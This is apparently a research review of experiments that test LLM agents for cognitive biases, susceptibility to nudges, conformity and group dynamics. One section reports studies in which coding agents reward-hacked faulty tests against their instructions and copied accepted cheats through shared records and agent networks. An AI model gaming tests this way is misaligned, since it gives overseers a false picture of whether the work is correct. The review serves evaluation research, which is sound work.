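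Recall of the textbook experiment seems to explain part of the result. When the prompt named the experiment and gave no persona, conformity in gpt-oss-120B fell from 83.3% with the lines to 39.2% with the invented symbols. The larger Llama model conformed only when the prompt both named the experiment and gave it the agreeable persona. It then followed the group in 46.2% of runs with lines and 3.8% with symbols, as expected if it was recalling the experiment. The comparison is imperfect, because Llama models working alone made errors on up to 10% of the symbol tasks. The agreeable persona is also close to an order to conform, and the sceptical persona eliminated conformity in all three models.

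The 0% result gives limited reassurance. The agent could see the correct line for itself, whereas colleagues on a ward may know something that the agent doesn't. The peers in this experiment also followed a script, so the result doesn't show how an agent would behave in a group where every member is a live agent.

Naming an experiment can produce the expected behaviour, but *HumanStudy-Bench* provides some evidence that not every successful replication depends on models recognising the study they are in. It reran two studies with four models, either rewording the materials or replacing names with generic descriptions. One was Joshua Knobe's study of side effects, in which 82% of people said that a company chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said that a chairman whose plan happened to help the environment had done so intentionally. The other was a trust game, where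 one player sends money that triples on the way and the other decides how much to return. The score was the probability that the agents' data and the human data support the same conclusion. Neither kind of rewriting changed it by more than 5.2 percentage points.

When the models then tried to name the source, DeepSeek V3.2 identified Knobe's study in every run and gpt-oss-120B in only 5%, yet both reproduced the human result almost perfectly. DeepSeek identified the trust game study in 95% of runs and gpt-oss-120B in 65%, but both reproduced its result poorly. Being able to name a study was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its result. The check covers only two studies, and the rewritten versions kept the original numbers, structure and answer options, so a model might still recognise the design. The findings are compatible with Bose's result, because naming a study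 after answering is different from reading its name beforehand.

### Anchoring

Researchers measure anchoring by giving some participants a high number before they make an estimate and others a low one:

anchoring index = (estimate after the high anchor − estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor).

Suppose an insurer's agent estimates the cost of repairing a flooded kitchen. In half the runs, the tester first asks whether the cost is more or less than £2,000, and in the other half, more or less than £10,000. If the median estimates are £4,000 and £8,000, the anchoring index is (8,000 − 4,000) ÷ (10,000 − 2,000) = 0.5, close to the human figure of about 0.49. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the median estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. The index measures the anchor's influence, not the agent's accuracy, so an agent that answered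 £50,000 in every run would score 0.

Bose ran this experiment on gpt-oss-120B only. On general-knowledge questions, the median index was exactly 0 under every persona, whether or not the experiment was named. On invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01. The index therefore depended mainly on whether the model already had an answer. Naming the experiment slightly raised the index on invented quantities, so recognition of the experiment cannot explain the main pattern.

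It may be wrong to call this a bias. If the only information about an imaginary commodity is that somebody has mentioned the number 400, then 400 is a reasonable guess. Bose gives this reading equal weight, and points out that the model differs from people mainly in not shifting its estimates part of the way towards the anchor, as people do even when they know something about the quantity. To test whether the model ever does so, an experimenter would need questions on which it has partial knowledge, and Bose has not run those. Telling the model that dice had produced the anchor would also help, because the anchor would then be useless as a hint.

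The result matters for deployment on either reading. No model has memorised the cost of repairing this particular kitchen. If the first figure comes from a contractor who wants the job, an agent that adopts it will overpay, even if adopting it would have been reasonable with an honest source. A test based on general knowledge would miss this problem.

### Framing and sunk costs

In the textbook framing problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, fewer people choose the certain option. The framing effect is the percentage who choose the certain option in the first version minus the percentage who choose it in the second. Among people, the difference is about 50 points.

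When the prompt neither named the experiment nor gave the model a persona, gpt-oss-120B chose the certain option almost every time under both descriptions, an effect of 2 points. When the prompt named the experiment, the model chose the certain option in 99.4% of runs about lives saved and 37.5% of runs about lives lost, an effect of 61.9 points. Naming the experiment produced a larger effect, 78.7 points, on an invented scenario about logistics failures. If the model were simply recalling the published answer, the effect should have been larger on the disease problem, which that answer comes from. The model may still have learned how framing experiments in general are supposed to turn out. However, Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 61.9 and 78.7 may come from incidental differences between the two texts. When the prompt named the experiment and also gave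 the model the sceptical persona, the effect reversed to −31.9 points on the disease problem and −45.6 on the invented one.

The 2-point effect is weaker evidence of immunity to wording than it looks. If an agent strongly prefers the certain option, the wording may shift that preference slightly without ever changing the agent's choice. A more sensitive test would improve the gamble until the agent chose each option about half the time, and then change the wording.

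The sunk-cost test has a similar weakness. In the human studies, people were about 35 points more likely to continue a failing project if they had already spent money on it. For gpt-oss-120B, the effect was exactly zero in nine of the 12 combinations and at most 1.9 points in the others. But the scenarios stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. In a real deployment, the agent would often have to work this out itself from a project file that repeatedly mentions past spending.

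### Refusals and tests that break

The fifth experiment divides people into groups on a trivial basis, such as a preference for Klee's or Kandinsky's paintings, and asks them to share points between members. People tend to favour their own group. The model gpt-oss-120B refused the task quite often. When the experiment was named in the textbook version, which uses the painters, the model refused in 23.8% of runs without a persona, 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the sceptical one. Naming the experiment raised refusals for the painters' groups from 14.4% to 23.8% but lowered them for invented groups from 19.4% to 10.0%, perhaps because the name made it clear that the task with invented groups was a harmless exercise.

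Refusals can distort the average of the remaining answers. Suppose 38 of 160 runs end in refusal, and the other 122 show average favouritism of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 gives everything to the agent's own group. The true average across all 160 runs would be 0.17 if the 38 had split evenly, or 0.41 if they had given everything to their own group. The 122 answers don't show which is closer to the truth. Bose nearly missed the refusals because the model wrote curly apostrophes and the software, which looked for phrases with straight ones, classed the refusals as unreadable replies.

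Two of the experiments failed. One tested whether a small favour makes the recipient more willing to grant a demanding request. Agents with the agreeable persona always agreed and those with the sceptical persona almost never did, with or without the favour, so the test measured only the effect of the persona. In the other, agents stated a preference and estimated how many others shared it. The "others" were more runs of the same model, so nearly all of them shared the preference, and the agents appeared to underestimate a consensus that the experimenter had created. This test would need an outside population for comparison.

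Bose considered combining the results into a single replication score but abandoned the idea because an average would have hidden the differences between effects that depend on a name, on missing knowledge or on willingness to take part. Those differences are provisional, because only the conformity experiment used more than one model, and its three models disagreed. The other four results come from gpt-oss-120B at one temperature, through one provider. They are a good reason to run these checks on another model, but not a basis for predicting the outcome.

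Some biases appear in several models even without a famous name to prompt them. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without a trigger for bias on three older models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. On opinion questions with several options, the models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. Instructions meant to neutralise biases greatly reduced this dependence on position but lowered accuracy on judgement problems by 4.4 points. An instruction to avoid bias therefore needs testing before anyone relies on it.

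### Why watch what an agent does

All of the tests so far ask for a judgement about a described situation. Cherep and colleagues argue that systems which act on people's behalf need tests of how they act, because a successful result may not show how it was achieved. For example, two coding agents may both pass every test of a repair, although one fixed the fault and the other only wrote in the answers needed to pass. Two customer service agents may earn the same satisfaction ratings, one by resolving complaints and the other by refunding everybody.

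If two agents score the same on a measure of success but differ in the property of interest, such as their strategy, then that measure does not identify the property. A behavioural test adds a measurement of the agents' actions that differs whenever the property does. For customer service agents, the tester could vary how serious and complicated the complaints are. An agent that handles all of them identically is probably following a script.

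Cherep and colleagues answer the objection that only results count by arguing that an agent's method is often the best guide to its results once conditions change. They cite an example from robotics, where a very simple controller that ignores its sensors can match learned controllers on standard walking tests. When the sensors become noisy, the simple controller keeps working while the learned ones get much worse, a difference that the original scores did not measure. Developers could also add more goals to the score, but only for properties that somebody has already noticed and found a way to measure.

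Testing a model's actions also reduces the problem of recall. A model can repeat the published answer to the disease problem, but it cannot recall the contents of a basket that the experimenter has just filled at random. If the model loses points for looking inside, its choices show how many points it will give up for information, which a written statement about being careful would not show. The model might still recognise that it is being tested.

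### Nudges in a game with hidden prizes

In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) extended their earlier basket game from eight models to 14. The agent sees how many points each kind of prize is worth, but not how many of each kind the baskets contain. It usually loses 2 points for each of those numbers it uncovers. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184. Each model played 300 to 340 rounds for each type of nudge and style of prompt. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same game.

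When the game offered a basket as the default, people chose it 88% of the time, compared with 51% without the nudge. Four models, including GPT-4o, accepted the default every time, and GPT-5 Mini did so 99% of the time. Most models also chose that basket about 51% of the time without the nudge, so the default raised the rate by roughly 49 percentage points for the most compliant models, compared with 37 for people.

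Suggestions distinguish good judgement from compliance more clearly, because the game suggested baskets at random. The timing of a suggestion therefore had no bearing on its value. People took 35% of the suggestions that came before their first choice and 25% of those that came after it. Eight models took significantly more of the early ones. After a first choice, many models accepted 42% to 77%, while o3 Mini accepted only 7%. GPT-4o matched people's 171 points without suggestions, but scored lower than people when suggestions appeared.

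The third nudge, highlighting, made one kind of prize cheaper to uncover. Starting with that prize makes sense when it is valuable. When it was not, people still started with it 57% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4o, 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for GPT-5 Mini.

Cherep and colleagues also uncovered six numbers in advance to test whether agents could use good information. People earned 163 points when the six were random and 175 when a model of human decision-making had picked the most useful ones. GPT-5 improved from 172 to 180. GPT-4o Mini readily followed defaults and suggestions, but its earnings stayed between 130 and 138 whatever numbers it saw.

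The strongest reasoning models were much closer to people. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people on defaults, suggestions or highlighting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed only on highlighting. These results don't show that the models are equivalent to people, but they change the conclusion of the 2025 version, in which Cherep and colleagues described all eight models as oversensitive in some way. Dolan's (2026) headline, *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, fits the older and smaller models better than the strongest ones.

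Even for one model, the result depends on how much reasoning the operator pays for. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time with minimal reasoning, but with medium reasoning it accepted the default less often than people did. In the default game, low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium more than 100 times as much. A company that tests an agent at one setting and deploys it at a cheaper one therefore can't rely on the test results. More reasoning doesn't always help, either. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to start with the wrong highlighted prize, and it made the grocery-shopping agents in Halimeh and colleagues' study slightly more likely to follow a customer-satisfaction label.

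In Dolan's article, Manuel Cherep distinguishes nudges from attacks, which a security filter might detect and remove. Every menu has a first item and many forms have a default, so an agent must be able to choose well when nudges are present.

### Shopping on a realistic website

The basket game has known payoffs but doesn't resemble a shop. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ABxLab, a system that edits web pages before an agent sees them. In a simulated online shop, the agent opened two product pages, decided which product was better and put it in the cart. There were 50 pairs of similar products and ten short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!" Each message appeared on the first product, the second or neither, which makes 50 × 10 × 3 = 1,500 trials. The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials overall, and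 30 people each made 50 choices between the same pairs.

| Change in the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the higher rating | 5.0 | 61.8 | 46.7 | 2.9 |
| It is cheaper | 9.4 | 24.5 | 32.5 | −0.9 |
| It carries a message | 9.9 | 13.4 | 37.2 | 0.5 |
| The agent viewed it first | 4.0 | 16.7 | −9.2 | 88.8 |

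Among people, only the effect of the messages was statistically significant. The agents responded far more strongly to ratings than people did, and for 15 of the 17 models a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points or more. GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever product was shown first, and almost nothing else affected its choice.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive than people to all of these signals, but their figures for the messages support a narrower claim. In the only condition that was also tested on people, nine of the 17 models responded less to the messages than people did. The largest effects, such as 53 points for GPT-5 and 62 for GPT-4o, come from trials in which both products had the same rating and price. Following a message is more reasonable when little else distinguishes the products, and people might have done so too,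 but no human group was tested on those trials.

It is also debatable whether a strong response to ratings is a fault, since the user had expressed no preferences. Two other behaviours are harder to defend. Viewing order carries no information about a product, yet it significantly affected the choices of 13 of the 17 models when ratings were matched, usually in favour of the product viewed second. The size of a difference also mattered surprisingly little. Even when one product cost twice as much, the agents only modestly preferred the cheaper one, yet small differences could nearly decide the choice when ratings were equal. A person on a budget would usually care more about saving £50 than 50 pence.

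A further test on six models included a description of the user in the prompt. The agents followed messages citing experts almost every time when the prompt said that the user valued expert recommendations, but those messages had almost no effect when it said that the user distrusted them. Mentioning a tight budget made price the dominant factor in the choice and largely suppressed the influence of ratings. An operator can use such descriptions to protect customers, but a passing remark about money might also lead the agent to disregard quality.

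These experiments are closer to real use than a written scenario, because the agent has to read pages, scroll and click. They are still simpler than actual shopping. The agent chose between two products, saw text without pictures and spent no real money, and no customer could return the product. Real shops offer more products, with clearer differences between them, which could make the effects smaller or larger.

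### Agents that buy, book or choose treatments

These questions have become practical. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes Google's launch in May of a shopping hub called Universal Cart, along with updates to a protocol that lets agents complete purchases on their own. The ABxLab results are the most relevant to such agents, although anyone deploying a newer model should rerun the experiments at the reasoning setting that customers will get. Testers should first check whether swapping the order of two products changes the purchase, since no customer preference could justify that. They should then vary the price gap and see whether the agent responds to its size.

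An agent booking travel would meet the same features in preselected insurance, "recommended" hotels and rooms "available only for the next hour". None of the experiments here tested bookings, where cancellation terms and several linked choices could change the result. The basket game at least suggests that testers should include suggestions with no value, because an agent that accepts both good and bad suggestions will look competent as long as most of them are good.

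The evidence on treatment choices is more indirect. Cherep and colleagues mention medical treatment as a decision that people may delegate, but their experiments cover only consumer goods. The conformity and framing results appeared mainly when the prompt named the experiment, so they are weak evidence that agents would behave the same way in a clinic. The anchoring result is worth testing directly, because the model can't have memorised a patient's risk, and a figure in the referral letter might determine its estimate. The effect of user descriptions is also worth testing. If a patient mentions disliking needles, the agent should give that some weight but not rule out a far more effective injection.

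Human behaviour is a poor standard for judging an agent used in high-stakes settings. If an agent is given the same patient and the same evidence, but recommends surgery or medication depending on which is listed first, it is unreliable even if doctors do the same.

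## Testing how agents behave in groups

Most of the agents described so far worked alone. In a group, each agent's output becomes part of another agent's prompt, so a small tendency in one agent can spread through the group or die out. Suppose one of a hospital's agents enters a wrong allergy in a shared record. If each wrong entry leads on average to 0.5 further ones, there will be about two wrong entries in total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each leads to two further ones, the number of new errors doubles at every step until no unaffected agents remain. Testing a single agent can measure how often the first error happens, but not how many more it causes.

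### Ways to build a group

The simplest design places one live agent among scripted peers, whose messages the experimenter writes in advance. Every live agent then faces the same pressure, and the experimenter can vary one feature of it. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) used one live agent and six scripted ones. On one measure, the conformity of Llama 3 70B fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when three peers shared an opinion instead of six. On another, the conformity of Qwen2 72B rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when the majority shrank from six to five.

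Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked models the same question many times before and after showing them a manufactured consensus. Suppose a model answers A in 90% of runs beforehand and 60% afterwards. Comparing one run from before with one from after would miss the shift 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6), because the model would answer A in both. Using repeated runs, they found that frontier models conform, whereas Bose's models hardly ever did unless the prompt named the experiment. The two studies used different models and questions, so neither gives a general rate of conformity.

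Experiments with scripted peers miss feedback because the peers cannot react to the participant, so other designs use live agents. In a repeated game, the same two players meet for several rounds and see what happened in earlier ones. In a naming game, random pairs from a larger population try to say the same word. In a network, each agent sees only its neighbours' work, so the experimenter can follow a behaviour as it moves from agent to agent.

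### Repeated games

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play 1,224 ten-round games. In each round, both players choose one of two options, and the points depend on both choices. The prompts called the options F and J because words like "cooperate" might have influenced the result.

In one study's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 8 points each and two who defect get 5 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 10, and the cooperator gets nothing. One scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated at first and then defected for the rest of the game, scoring 90 points to its opponent's 10. If it had gone back to cooperating after the first round, it would have scored 72 and its opponent 82, raising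 their combined total from 100 to 154.

Whether never forgiving a defection is a fault depends on the agent's job. Defecting throughout is the textbook solution when both players know how many rounds there are, but if two firms' purchasing agents never forgave a late delivery, both firms would lose money. Changing the order and names of the options, the units of the payoffs or the cover story did not alter GPT-4's behaviour. GPT-4 did begin to cooperate again when the prompt mentioned that the other player might make mistakes. This doesn't undermine the finding, because the extra sentence gives the agent a reason to interpret a defection differently.

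GPT-4 did worse in a game where two players score only if they choose the same option, but each has a different favourite. When they match, the player who favours that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7. People often solve this by taking turns. Against a scripted partner that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so they matched in five of the ten rounds. It scored 50 points, but would have scored 85 by taking turns.

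GPT-4 could nevertheless recognise the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards, but it still chose its own favourite. It began to take turns only when it had to predict its partner's move before each choice. The same prompt also produced more matching choices when GPT-4 played with humans, in an experiment with 195 people. Testing only GPT-4's predictions would have given false reassurance about how well it would coordinate with its partner.

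These models are old, but newer ones do not necessarily cooperate more. Shirado (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in six economic games. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce cooperation, and groups with more of them earned less over repeated rounds.

### Conventions that no agent chose

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention a wider population, and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing. With three of the four models tested, the whole group still settled on one letter by about the 15th round, while the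 fourth, Llama 2, took longer.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half, so an audit of individual agents at that stage would have found no bias. By the third interaction, they chose M 56.3% of the time because they responded unevenly to failed matches. After failing with M and then Q, an agent chose M next in 85% of cases, but after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q in only 45%. Each extra M then entered another agent's memory and tilted the group further towards M.

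The researchers also tested how easily a settled convention could change, by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2%, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. A similar experiment with people put the threshold at about 25%. With a range this wide, nobody can state a generally safe proportion of faulty agents.

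Group size also affects which option agents settle on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, 1,365 in all, and used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. When GPT-4o agents had to agree on either "White" or "African", they had a 60% chance of settling on "African" in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and almost exactly 100% in groups of 1,000. A tester who tried only groups of three would see a nearly even split, but a large deployment would settle on "African" nearly every time.

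The direction of a preference can also change with group size. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". This counts against extrapolating from one agent, or from a small group, to a large one. It is not evidence that such groups would treat anyone unfairly, because the words in this game are only labels to agree on.

### Following the majority

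Agents in a naming game meet one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) instead showed each agent what all the others had chosen. The paper appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, and Dolan (2026) reported it for a general audience in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*.

Each agent began with a random opinion on which of two equally good options to choose. One agent at a time received a list of everyone else's opinions and chose again, until each had done so about ten times. In groups of 50, agents built on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 simulations, while those built on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

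For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing option A followed the same curve:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

Here m is A's lead, meaning the share of agents for A minus the share for B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The "majority force", β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose A leads by 30 agents to 20, so m = 0.2. If β is 3, the next agent has a 77% chance of choosing A, and if all the agents chose again with that probability, the expected lead would grow to 0.54. If β is 0.5, the chance is only 55%, and the expected lead would shrink to 0.10. Small leads tend to grow when β is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

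For most models, β fell as groups became larger, so agreement became very unlikely beyond a certain size. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these figures with the 150 to 200 people a person can socialise with effectively without rigid rules. The comparison is loose, because the agents received a complete list of opinions and made only an arbitrary choice.

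Joining the majority is sensible when two options are equally good. A follow-up by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested 100 pairs of opinions on which models often do lean one way. The formula then becomes P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))], where h is the strength and direction of the leaning. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" settled on self-identification. When 45 of the 50 started with biological sex classification, almost every group stayed with it. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model settled on renewable energy from every starting point.

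The paper estimates that a lasting consensus against the model's own leaning is possible for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 Mini. It calls such a consensus "misaligned", though the opinion need not be harmful. The agents saw only a list of positions, without arguments, and the two commercial models ran with little or no reasoning. Agents that can give reasons or spend longer on the question might not form such a consensus so easily.

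### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The agents' instructions prohibited this behaviour, whereas the conventions and opinions in the studies above broke no rules. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, most of them built on GPT-5.6 Luna.

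Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, while a cheating agent might write code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The increase came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, not from working in a team. Single agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

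In later rounds, 94% of agents cheated if the record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. Part of that gap may arise because some problems are easier to cheat on, which makes both the first cheat and later ones more likely. Another experiment avoided this weakness by setting the number of accepted cheats in the record. With no accepted cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, as did 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents and 9% of GPT-4.1 agents. With one accepted cheat, the shares were 96%, 58% and 86% respectively.

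Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. With no cheating in 84 cases, its true cheating rate in such cases could still be as high as about 4%. The ranking of models may also depend on the setting. Vaid points out that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

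Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission or because it shows them a method that works, and both reasons seem to matter. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Catching a cheat gives limited protection if other agents can still read it. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting the cheat from the record would stop the spread.

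Warnings from honest teammates helped most before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if the record labelled it as accepted. Cheating also carried over to new work within a conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

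For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted correct code, and the other 191 agents were live. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it was 12% at the same point. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

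Agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours, so the gap between 44% and 2% may not be due to exposure alone. Something else in a neighbourhood, such as honest agents failing, could have pushed several agents towards cheating at once. Vaid found that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. The experiments with planted records provide better evidence that exposure causes cheating. Cheating also depended on the task, as the network agents followed the rule in all 3,055 submissions on a second problem.

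### Why 256 agents can count as ten

Agents in one group share a problem, a history and one another's mistakes, so their results tend to be alike. The correlation within groups, r, measures how alike. It is 0 if two agents from the same group are no more similar than two from different groups, and 1 if the members of each group all behave identically. The design effect is

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is now the number of agents in a group. It is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of an average: each agent contributes its own variation, plus a shared part, r, for each of the other m − 1 agents. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would carry the same information.

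With 256 agents and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 255 × 0.1 = 26.5. The group therefore carries about as much information as 256 ÷ 26.5 ≈ 10 independent agents.

| Design, with r = 0.1 | Total agents | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 256 | 256 | 10 |
| 1 group of 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 12 groups of 256 | 3,072 | 116 |
| 12 groups of 512 | 6,144 | 118 |
| 24 groups of 256 | 6,144 | 232 |

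A single group, however large, provides no more information than 1/r independent agents, which is ten here. With 12 groups of 256 agents, doubling the number of groups would double the information, while doubling the size of each group would add the same number of agents but almost no information.

When a naming game ends in consensus, every agent in a group gives the same answer, so the correlation between answers within a group (r) is 1. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game 40 times with some models, using 24 agents in each run. Those runs therefore provide 40 observations of which letter wins, not 960.

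The same arithmetic applies to Vaid's comparison of networks with and without warnings. Each condition had 764 live agents from only four networks. If the agents were independent, the 18-point difference between 30% and 12% would have a margin of error of about 4 points. With r = 0.1, the margin would be about 18 points, and the networks alone would barely be enough evidence that warnings work. But Vaid also tested warnings on separate agents with planted records, where cheating fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. The headline total of 20,111 agents needs similar care because 9,167 of them come from the network experiment, where Vaid counts each agent once in every round.

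The experimenter should assign whole groups to conditions at random. If only half the agents in each network received the warning, their code would reach the unwarned agents and blur the comparison. The simplest sound analysis compares one figure per group, such as the percentage of agents that cheated. Each network then counts as a single observation, so 12 networks are a small sample. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in those where an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another, but Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

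### Approving systems one agent at a time

City St George's, the university where Flint and Baronchelli work, notes that safety evaluations almost always test one agent alone. Such an evaluation could give false reassurance about an agent that will work in a team. A software company that approved GPT-5.6 Luna because it cheated in only 7% of solo trials would have no warning of what happens once an accepted cheat enters the shared record.

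Testing agents alone can also overstate the risk of using them in groups. Flint and colleagues cite research in which pairs of agents that debated were substantially more accurate than single agents. An agent that seems to make too many errors on its own may be acceptable where other agents reliably catch them.

Approval should therefore apply to a specific arrangement, defined by how many agents there are, what they see of one another's work, and what the system labels as accepted. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. Twenty approved agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so nobody can test every combination. But a hospital can test the combination it plans to use, and retest it when it adds an agent or changes the shared record.

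### Groups that mix models, tools and people

Most of the live groups in these experiments were copies of one model, but a real workplace may combine several. Hu and colleagues found that agents built on small open-weight models could induce reward hacking in stronger closed models, so adding a stronger model doesn't necessarily protect a team. A stronger model might still help if it reported faults as consistently as Claude Opus 5.5 did, but Vaid did not test live teams of different models.

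Agents may also respond differently to peers they regard as their own kind. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a human version of the Asch experiment in which conformity reached 58% under pressure from the participants' own group and 8% under pressure from outsiders. If agents do the same, an experiment with identical copies could overstate how much they would conform in a mixed team.

Tools could change the results in either direction. The agents in the naming and opinion experiments had no outside source to consult. On a hospital ward, one agent might check a blood test and end a false consensus, but if the laboratory record were wrong, every agent that checked it would make the same error.

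Experiments with agents alone cannot measure how agents affect the people in a group. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. But as the proportion of agents grew, people faced more pressure to conform to the group's wording and agreed less with the group's final description. A doctor who readily overrules one agent may therefore find it harder to overrule five that agree, even if all five copied the same mistake.

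## Repeating, varying and preregistering the experiment

Agents in the same group resemble one another, so 256 of them can provide as little information as ten. Similarly, if a phrase in a shared prompt biases the agent towards a certain answer, it does so in every run, and a thousand more runs only measure the effect of that phrase more precisely. To find out whether a result is stable, researchers have to vary the experiment as well as repeat it.

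### Where the variation comes from

A model's answers can still vary when the prompt stays the same. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures this variation by asking each model each question with ten random seeds and taking the standard deviation of the answers. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers to a question, the paper treats the variation as undefined, because a model that always refuses would otherwise look perfectly stable. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but may not remove it. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, point out that the hardware can still make outputs differ, and that some models, such as GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature. Variation between runs matters most when somebody acts on a single answer, as a government might in a nuclear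 crisis.

The way a prompt is written is a separate source of variation. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They described each agent in the prompt as a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, and formatted this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. Changing how the prompt displayed the earlier rounds mostly changed cooperation rates by less than 10 points. It would have been hard to predict which of these two changes would matter without testing both.

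The answer format can also produce a pattern that looks like a judgement. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences containing "probably", "might" or "must". Most models leaned towards one answer whatever the question. A model that always answers yes is right half the time if half the correct answers are yes. The researchers therefore calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions where yes was correct and questions where no was correct, and used the lower figure, so a model that always answers yes scores zero. On this measure, only nine of the 29 models beat chance. If a triage agent had to say only whether a case was urgent, a bias towards yes could be mistaken for medical caution.

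Hasan and colleagues also found accuracy gaps of up to 64 points between questions with the same literal meaning, depending on the wording of the negation. But in ordinary English, "Is it not correct that...?" suggests that the asker expects a yes, unlike "Is it incorrect that...?" Before calling a result fragile, a researcher should check that people would understand both versions the same way.

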